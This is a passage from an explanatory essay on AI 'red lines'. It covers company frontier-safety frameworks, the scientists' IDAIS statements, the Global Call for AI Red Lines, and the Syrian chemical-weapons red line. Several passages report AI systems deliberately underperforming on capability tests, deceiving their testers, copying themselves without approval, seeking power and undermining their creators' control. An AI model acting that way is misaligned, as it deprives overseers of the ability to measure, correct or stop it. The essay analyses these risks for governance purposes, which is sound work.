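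In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which keeps the phrase "red line" for thresholds of intolerable risk. The framework adds yellow lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where its developer may deploy it routinely and keep monitoring it. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

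The yellow line gives a developer time to act. A company with only one line may discover that a model has crossed it months before its safeguards are ready, and will then be tempted to dispute the test result. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are similar, and should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's two levels also roughly match the Chinese yellow and red lines, since a High model may go on sale with safeguards, but development stops if a model reaches Critical. Anthropic's Red Line Capabilities of 2024 were closer to yellow lines in this scheme, because crossing one called for better protection.

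The Chinese framework's risk analysis also covers the deployment environment and the source of the threat, as well as capability, so the same model might be acceptable in a closed laboratory but intolerable as a free download. This makes the line more realistic but harder for outsiders to check, because they have to assess those conditions as well as the model.

### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause alone

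Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This commitment applied regardless of what others did. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite that ended the commitment.

The policy now lists safeguards for each threshold in two columns, one for what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies and one for its recommendations to all frontier developers. The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

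Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

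An appendix contains the remaining commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
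- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list does not include a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that prompted the rewrite. "Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would not trigger either commitment to delay.

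Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, which it said had always been true. The current text adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Any company is free to pause, but the 2023 policy had stated publicly in advance when Anthropic would have to pause.

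| Version of Anthropic's policy | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, with a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Capability Thresholds; a reasoned case in place of preset tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New CBRN threshold concerning help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard |
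| 3.0 | February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations; regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; redactions in public Risk Reports disclosed |

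Anthropic's repeated work on its AI research threshold shows how hard it is to word a line in advance. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic had to explain that this meant two years' progress in one, not twice the productivity of each researcher. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain. Version 3.4 then addressed the possibility that AI tools might speed research up dramatically while other obstacles slowed it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

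OpenAI has revised its framework less often but has changed what it covers. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 graded models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on specific risks.

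Law has since led OpenAI to cover some of those areas again. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, but the new document also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. Its models were by then reaching the framework's highest thresholds, and most of the document, according to Axios, dated back to 2023.

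### What the promise is worth

The companies' best argument is that a threshold ties precautions to evidence, so the burden is heaviest when a company has a model that might actually help someone make a weapon. A general moratorium would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, and waiting for proof of harm would mean waiting for an attack. Thresholds also work without legislation. OpenAI has described its framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning a response, written well before its models had reached the levels it covers.

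A threshold can also change priorities inside a company before any model crosses it. Anthropic reported in May 2024 that about 8 per cent of its employees were working on security or related areas, and credited its policy with giving the security team clear targets. Some of this work might have happened anyway, since its models were becoming more valuable to thieves.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that good practice spreads. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the new hire to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. There is some independent support for this in the footnotes to OpenAI's framework, where OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities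 and safeguards parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. GovAI says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The obvious objection is that the companies set their own limits. A developer that earns money from new models has a reason to set the threshold just above the model it is about to sell, or to require only safeguards it already has. Anthropic's policy is open to this suspicion. Eight days before the company first put ASL-3 into effect, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to it. That reasoning may well be right, but it would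 have been more persuasive if Anthropic had offered it a year earlier.

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that naming the worrying test results in advance helps to stop commercial pressure from relaxing standards, even if the resulting thresholds are somewhat crude. Five months later it gave up preset tests, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. It instead required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how elaborate such a case has become. To address the danger that a model might secretly work against its developers, the company argues for eight separate claims, including that its own threat modelling is sufficient. An expert can learn far more from this than from a pass mark, but nobody can tell at a glance whether the company has kept its promise.

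The companies also judge themselves. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In either case, no outsider had a say in how OpenAI staffed the work its thresholds depend on.

Anthropic has gone some way to meet this objection. It must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, approves the reviewers and can request further reviews. Amodei adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded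 evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees. These are real checks on the company's claims, but they do not give anyone outside it the power to stop a release.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, disclosed the lapses, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic defends such changes by saying that a fixed policy would soon be wrong, and that it publishes every new version with a record of the changes.

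Fearon's account of audience costs helps to show what that openness achieves. A company that announces a threshold and then ignores it will lose some standing with its staff, customers and regulators, but it may lose much less if it revises the threshold first, especially if the change is technical. Publishing the revisions increases the loss somewhat, because critics can compare the versions, but the company still makes the decision.

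Competitor clauses are the most serious weakness, because they can loosen a company's promises just when rivals are behaving worst. OpenAI added one in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the release, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has also warned that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. With Anthropic's version 3.0, all three companies had tied some of their promises to competitors' conduct.

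The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company but becomes dangerous when several rely on it. If five companies offer models that would give a would-be poisoner the same help, withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing. Each company could therefore truthfully report that it adds hardly any risk, although together they created all of it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival does not solve the problem, because the standard then depends on the least careful company in the market.

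Anthropic has made that argument harder for itself to use. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Trust must both approve, and the company must explain what it knows about its rivals and what it has done to seek regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

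Both companies have recently slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). So a company can hold back alone, at least briefly, which weakens the case for making every such promise depend on competitors. But Anthropic's leaders chose the length of their delay, and the company's published thresholds gave outsiders no basis for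 demanding one.

Amodei still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wants legislation to control the pace of development instead, and Anthropic plans its own policy on this by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers accept the same series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before continuing. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. It has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be or what a company would have to show to pass it.

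## Lines proposed by scientists and the 2025 Global Call

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists named five limits for AI systems, long before OpenAI proposed common thresholds for all leading developers. The scientists had no power to impose these limits. In September 2025, a larger and more varied group asked governments to use their power to impose limits on AI.

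### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners. There have been five, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026): near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026.

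Most signatories of the statements are academics, but IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also names some with influence in government and industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of a state think tank that helps write China's AI standards signed in Shanghai. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next two statements.

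The signatories' mix of nationalities matters because China and the United States build most of the strongest models and distrust each other's motives. If only Americans had proposed a limit, Chinese officials could easily dismiss it as an attempt to hold China back, and American officials could do the same with a Chinese proposal. Both governments would find it harder to dismiss wording that their own leading scientists had signed.

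The meetings also give scientists a way to reach officials. On the second day in Beijing, the participants presented their lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account from the organisers' side. A news report carried by Today in the Markets described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit approval. But enthusiasm at a private meeting commits an official to very little, and China has not made the five lines law.

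The Beijing signatories wrote that coordination between scientists and governments had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. From 1957, for example, Soviet and Western physicists discussed arms control at the Pugwash conferences and took ideas back to their governments. The physicists were useful partly because a test ban raised technical questions, such as whether instruments could distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong sees a similar role for AI scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere. They could determine which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before release, and find ways to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights. Dong also warns that verification will not remove all the politics from the subject.

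### The five Beijing lines

The Beijing statement covers replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Its signatories called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it.

The replication line rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid the line by calling the result a different model. Copying is the easiest of the five to test, because testers can check whether a copy is running on another machine. Within nine months of the statement, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models had crossed the line. Self-improvement is harder to judge when people and AI systems build the next model together.

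The statement's red line on power seeking is that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A program that trades shares for its owner increases the money it controls, and an agent may ask for more computing power to finish a job. Neither seems undue, but the statement gives no test for what counts as undue.

Under the weapons line, AI should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This is an uplift standard, but it doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase. It also covers only design, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds extend to making a weapon. The same line forbids AI systems from violating the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but those conventions bind states, so strictly speaking an AI system cannot violate them.

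The signatories also said that no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent ...". A model that makes a human hacker ten times faster would not cross this line, however much damage the hacker did, because the line covers only attacks that the system executes autonomously.

The deception line protects the other four by ruling out any system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross them. If a model can deliberately underperform on tests of hacking ability, a low score is no evidence that it can't hack. Deception is also the hardest of the five to test for, since a model that deceives its testers will appear to have passed.

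The signatories' enforcement plan, published by IDAIS, is more concrete than some of the lines. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. They would then know which powerful systems existed on their territory and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and an international audit would check each country's rules against it. Only countries that passed would have access to global markets.

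Denying market access is a real penalty, and it has worked elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and so made staying out expensive. For AI, the penalty's effect would depend on whether developers could afford to lose access to the markets of the countries inside the agreement.

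Under the technical measures, scientists should work out how to test for each line before a model is at serious risk of crossing it. Developers should then bear the burden of showing that their systems will not cross the lines, using "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". An evaluation covers only the cases tested, whereas a proof would cover every case within its assumptions, and the "or" means developers can choose the easier standard. The signatories also asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

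### From Venice to London

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, says that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will stay within limits such as the Beijing lines.

The procedure begins with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. After release, automatic checks could shut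 a model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

Google DeepMind also uses safety cases, but its own governance body accepts or rejects them. The Venice procedure would give that decision to someone outside the company. It resembles the licensing of aircraft or nuclear reactors, where the operator waits for permission.

The scientists gave the main role to domestic authorities, and a government is more likely to let its own regulator inspect its companies than to admit foreign inspectors. But a government that wants its companies to win a technological race may appoint a lenient regulator, and its rivals will suspect it of doing so even when it hasn't. The Venice signatories therefore proposed creating an international body to get states to adopt minimum measures, and researching ways for states to check each other's claims. These might include independent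 audits, software records of how a company trained a model, and mechanisms built into AI chips. No state could yet rely on such methods to confirm what a rival had trained.

A writer for Futurism found the Venice statement "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". This criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, but the statement refers readers to the Beijing red lines.

The statement from the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was more urgent than earlier ones. Its signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* points out that previous statements had placed most of the danger in the future. The scientists again asked developers for safety assurance. They also called for research into systems that are safe by design and for verifiable global red lines on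 what AI systems do, with an international body to coordinate standards.

In Beijing the same group had mostly proposed banning abilities. It may have had to switch to banning behaviour. If existing models can already deceive their makers, a ban on the ability to deceive would be broken from the first day, but a ban on deception itself could still be kept.

The statement from the fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, does not use the phrase "red line". Its signatories warned that groups and individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds together, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A model that reached a threshold would undergo testing before release, and its developer would delay wider access while defenders repaired the flaws it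 could exploit. Delay matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights after release. The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded.

For biology, the London signatories proposed tiers of oversight similar to laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities so that developers would not make the important judgements alone. These thresholds look much more like Anthropic's or OpenAI's than like the Beijing lines, since a model that reaches one may still go on sale later. The main difference from the companies' policies is that the proposed thresholds would have legal force.

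### What the Global Call asks for

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories. By late 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

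People outside AI research also signed the Global Call. Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW when it oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons. Scott Wiener wrote California's Senate Bill 53, and Brando Benifei helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, but neither company signed. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation.

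The signatories want an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that are already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own plan aimed only to start negotiations by then. Countries might endorse a first set of lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could refine them. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a statement launching them.

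Governments have not come close to meeting the deadline. In September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

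The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Such a prohibition is stricter than a company threshold, which a developer may cross if its safeguards are good enough. However, the organisers also count company frameworks as red lines already in operation.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the campaign, uses impersonation to illustrate the difference between prohibiting a use and prohibiting a behaviour. A ban on use forbids anyone to direct an AI system to imitate a person, even though the system could do so, while a ban on behaviour requires that the system never claim to be human, whatever its instructions.

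The campaign gives ten examples, which it sorts into uses and behaviours.

| Kind | Subject | What governments would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Use | Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Use | Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
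| Use | Impersonation | Systems that deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human |
| Use | Children | AI-generated sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Deploying systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure |
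| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate their development |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Developing systems that nobody can switch off immediately if humans lose control |

The difference between "develop" and "deploy" matters a great deal in these lines. Governments would forbid companies to develop a system that can copy itself without permission, but would prohibit only the deployment of one that helps with weapons of mass destruction. A company could therefore build a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and keep it for its own staff without crossing the weapons line, even though someone could still steal it.

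The campaign wants any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. The Chemical Weapons Convention has close equivalents of all three, while the Biological Weapons Convention has only the prohibitions. National governments would put the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body would check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The agency's inspectors can measure uranium, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge what a model, stored as a file of numbers, is able to do.

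### Why the Call endorses no particular line

The organisers want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions together, with help from specialists in each field. The campaign suggests, for example, that a red line could be based on work such as the OPCW's March 2026 report on how people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons.

Leaving the lines open also keeps the coalition together. The termination example would be awkward for Z.ai, which has published the weights of many of its models, because nobody can immediately switch off a model that other people have copied onto their own computers. Z.ai could still sign the Call because signing did not commit it to that example. For the same reason, a campaigner against surveillance and an engineer worried about self-improving AI can support the same text.

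The Global Call gives governments nothing definite to accept or refuse, so a minister can praise the idea of AI red lines without giving up anything. The campaign cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 as a precedent, but the activists behind that treaty had a simple demand, a total ban on anti-personnel mines. A foreign minister who hesitated had to say which mines the country wanted to keep.

The organisers have tried to narrow the choice through six workshops, held over six months in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and twice in Paris. In every one, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six areas of risk emerged independently:

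- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The London session's list was not fully independent of the Call. The Future Society, which co-organised the Call, ran the session in December 2025 to build on it. The two lists also differ somewhat. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report on the session, lists seven areas. It combines manipulation with children's safety and adds the control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The 76 experts came from 16 countries and included staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, so their agreement on subjects still carries some weight.

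It is much easier to agree on which subjects need red lines than on where to draw them. On loss of control, some London participants wanted to ban AI systems from updating their own weights in real time, so that their abilities could not change faster than people could monitor them. That ban would also cover harmless programs, such as film recommenders that update continually. Others pointed out that AI systems already help to improve AI, so any cut-off would look arbitrary. On critical infrastructure, one proposal would let AI recommend an action but never carry it out without a human. The same report warns, in connection with weapons, that it is hard to tell whether a human in such a system is making a decision or rubber-stamping one.

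Several participants did not want a new treaty on weapons of mass destruction. They feared it would be weaker than the existing conventions, and preferred to ask international courts to apply those conventions to AI. More generally, participants broadly agreed that the most practical course was to build up matching national rules, procurement conditions and standards without waiting for a global treaty. Ten weeks earlier, the Call had given governments until the end of 2026 to reach an international agreement.

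### Whether rivals can agree on the worst outcomes

The case for seeking red lines anyway is that enemies can agree about disasters even when they agree about little else. At the launch of the Global Call, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that countries with no shared plan for AI still had to settle "what AI must never do", according to The Verge Today's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*.

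This might work partly because the expected loss from the act itself could deter a state, without any other state having to credibly threaten retaliation. An AI system that escaped human control, or an engineered pandemic, would harm the country it came from along with everyone else.

The argument then depends on how likely leaders think the disaster is. A government confident that its engineers can control a self-improving system will mainly see the gain. The argument also fits some of the campaign's examples much better than others. A state that uses AI for mass surveillance or to attack a rival's power grid expects other people to suffer, so it would need some outside reason to stop.

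The campaign has some historical precedent. States negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, despite deep hostility between the superpowers. MIRI is an American research institute that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites Xi Jinping's public agreement with Biden about nuclear weapons as a more recent sign that rivals can reach such agreements.

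The superpowers gave up little in the Cold War treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before negotiations on a ban were complete, and the Soviet Union signed the ban and cheated. Red lines in AI would require leading companies and their governments to give up something they want very much.

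The mine ban shows that fifteen months can be long enough to negotiate a treaty. Canada invited governments to negotiate it in October 1996, and 122 of them signed in December 1997. They moved so fast by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. A similar coalition on AI would leave out the United States and China, but it could still affect their companies by closing its markets to systems from countries without adequate rules, as the scientists proposed in Beijing. Its members would then have to refuse products that their own businesses and armies may want.

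### Vague lines and missing penalties

In Altman's terms, many of the proposed lines are imprecise and unverifiable. Four of the five Beijing lines depend on a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". The Global Call promises enforcement but does not specify a penalty for any particular violation. A government that wanted to cross such a line could dispute whether it had done so, and would not know what penalty to expect if it lost the dispute.

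According to the essay on the OECD's site, red lines can be made precise with work. Policymakers and experts would first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then go through the cases in between until very little doubt remained. For power seeking, the essay suggests a ban on actions that give a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or a list of special cases. The general wording is still far from a usable test, because "substantially" is vague and the ban might cover a coding assistant that installs a powerful new tool at its user's request. A list would be clearer, but an adversary could look for actions it omits.

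The essay argues that fines and prison sentences cannot deter an irreversible loss of control. It would instead require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the lines. Those who could not would be refused permission and have to redesign the system. The London workshop discussed a similar scheme, in which private certifiers licensed by government would audit models, and a developer that failed could lose its licence to operate. Neither scheme would help against a government that used AI for surveillance or put it in charge of nuclear weapons, since governments do not need a licence.

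Proving that a model will not cross a line is the harder problem. Suppose a model crosses a line with probability *p* each time someone tests it, and *n* independent tests find nothing. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so testers can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. To show that *p* is below one in a million, they would need about three million clean tests. Even that would not be enough, because people who want to misuse a model search for wording that gets past its safeguards rather than choosing requests at random. The essay therefore calls for systems that behave safely for essentially every input.

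The essay concludes that the developers of today's language models probably cannot prove this. It argues that the requirement should stand anyway, because the public's need for safety should set the standard, as it does for nuclear power stations. Regulators who applied that standard now would have to stop the release of most leading models, which is close to the general halt that Amodei rejects. They could instead accept weaker evidence, such as the test results and reasoned arguments that companies already produce. But they would then be deciding how much risk of crossing the line to allow, and the line would no longer be a prohibition "under any circumstances".

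## What followed when Syria used chemical weapons

The Syrian government crossed two kinds of line by using chemical weapons in its civil war. Its sarin attacks in 2013 crossed the red line that Barack Obama had drawn the year before, which was a threat by a state. Its later attacks also violated a state prohibition, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bound Syria from October 2013. Obama's threat brought a result within a month of the worst attack, while the Convention's members took seven years from the first chlorine attacks to impose a penalty.

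### What Obama said and what he left open

On 20 August 2012, Chuck Todd of NBC asked Obama at a White House press briefing whether he envisaged using the US military in Syria, if only to keep its chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama answered that his red line would be crossed if "we start seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would "change my calculus". He then spoke of "enormous consequences". The New York Times later reported that the remark was unscripted and had surprised his aides.

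Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" did not specify an amount, so a few sarin shells might fall short of it. Even after hundreds of people died in one morning, ABC News could still ask whether he had meant a single large attack or a pattern of attacks and large movements of weapons.

It was also unclear which acts would cross the line. Todd had asked about safekeeping, and Obama began his answer with the danger of weapons "falling into the hands of the wrong people". But an army that moved its sarin to a better-guarded depot would reduce that danger and still cross the line as worded, because it would be moving the weapons around. In September 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that Syria had moved some of its chemical weapons to secure them, and the US government did not treat this as crossing the line.

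By saying that his calculus would change, Obama committed himself only to reconsidering his response. He had been asked about military force, so most listeners heard a threat of force, but sanctions or arms for the rebels would also have fitted his words. Obama had been vague about both the demand and the consequence, a combination that Tertrais advises governments to avoid.

### The small attacks of spring 2013

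In December 2012 Obama warned Assad directly against using the weapons and no longer mentioned moving them. In March 2013 there were reports of small chemical attacks, including one at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, which the government and the rebels blamed on each other.

On 25 April, Miguel Rodriguez, who ran the president's relations with Congress, wrote to two senators that US intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. His letter, quoted in *Obama's Blurry Red Line* (Farley, 2013), restated the red line as any use of chemical weapons, or their transfer to terrorist groups. This dropped the president's earlier qualifier, "a whole bunch". On a call with reporters that day, an unnamed official added that the United States first had to "firmly establish" that the weapons had been used. The line was now stricter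 about the act, but the United States had given itself more time to decide whether anyone had crossed it.

On 13 June, Ben Rhodes, the deputy national security adviser, announced that US intelligence agencies now had high confidence that Assad's forces had used sarin several times, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people, and that the president's calculus had changed. The practical change was modest. *Syria "Red Line" Chronology* (Eoyang and Peritz, 2013) recounts that the administration promised weapons and ammunition to certain rebel groups but took no punitive action against Assad's forces.

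This first crossing gets much less attention than the second, but it may matter more for judging the threat. The White House said Assad had crossed the line, and as a result he faced a somewhat better-armed enemy. He could reasonably have concluded that the response to small attacks would be tolerable. It is unknown whether that conclusion played any part in planning the next attack.

### Ghouta and the turn to Congress

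Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. UN inspectors had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate the spring attacks. In September they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. Their mandate did not let them name who had fired the rockets. The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed the rebels.

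The death tolls differ by a factor of five.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| French intelligence | At least 281 | Victims visible in videos |
| British intelligence | At least 350 | No detailed account |
| Doctors Without Borders | 355 | Patients who died at three hospitals it supported |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Reports from its contacts in Syria |
| US government | 1,429, including at least 426 children | No detailed account |

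Part of this gap comes from how the deaths were counted. The three hospitals took in about 3,600 patients in under three hours but could not count people who died elsewhere, and a count from videos misses anyone who was not filmed, so those figures are minimums. The American figure may be closer to the truth or too high, and it is hard to tell which without a published method. The difference hardly mattered for the red line, because even the lowest count was far above anything reported in the spring.

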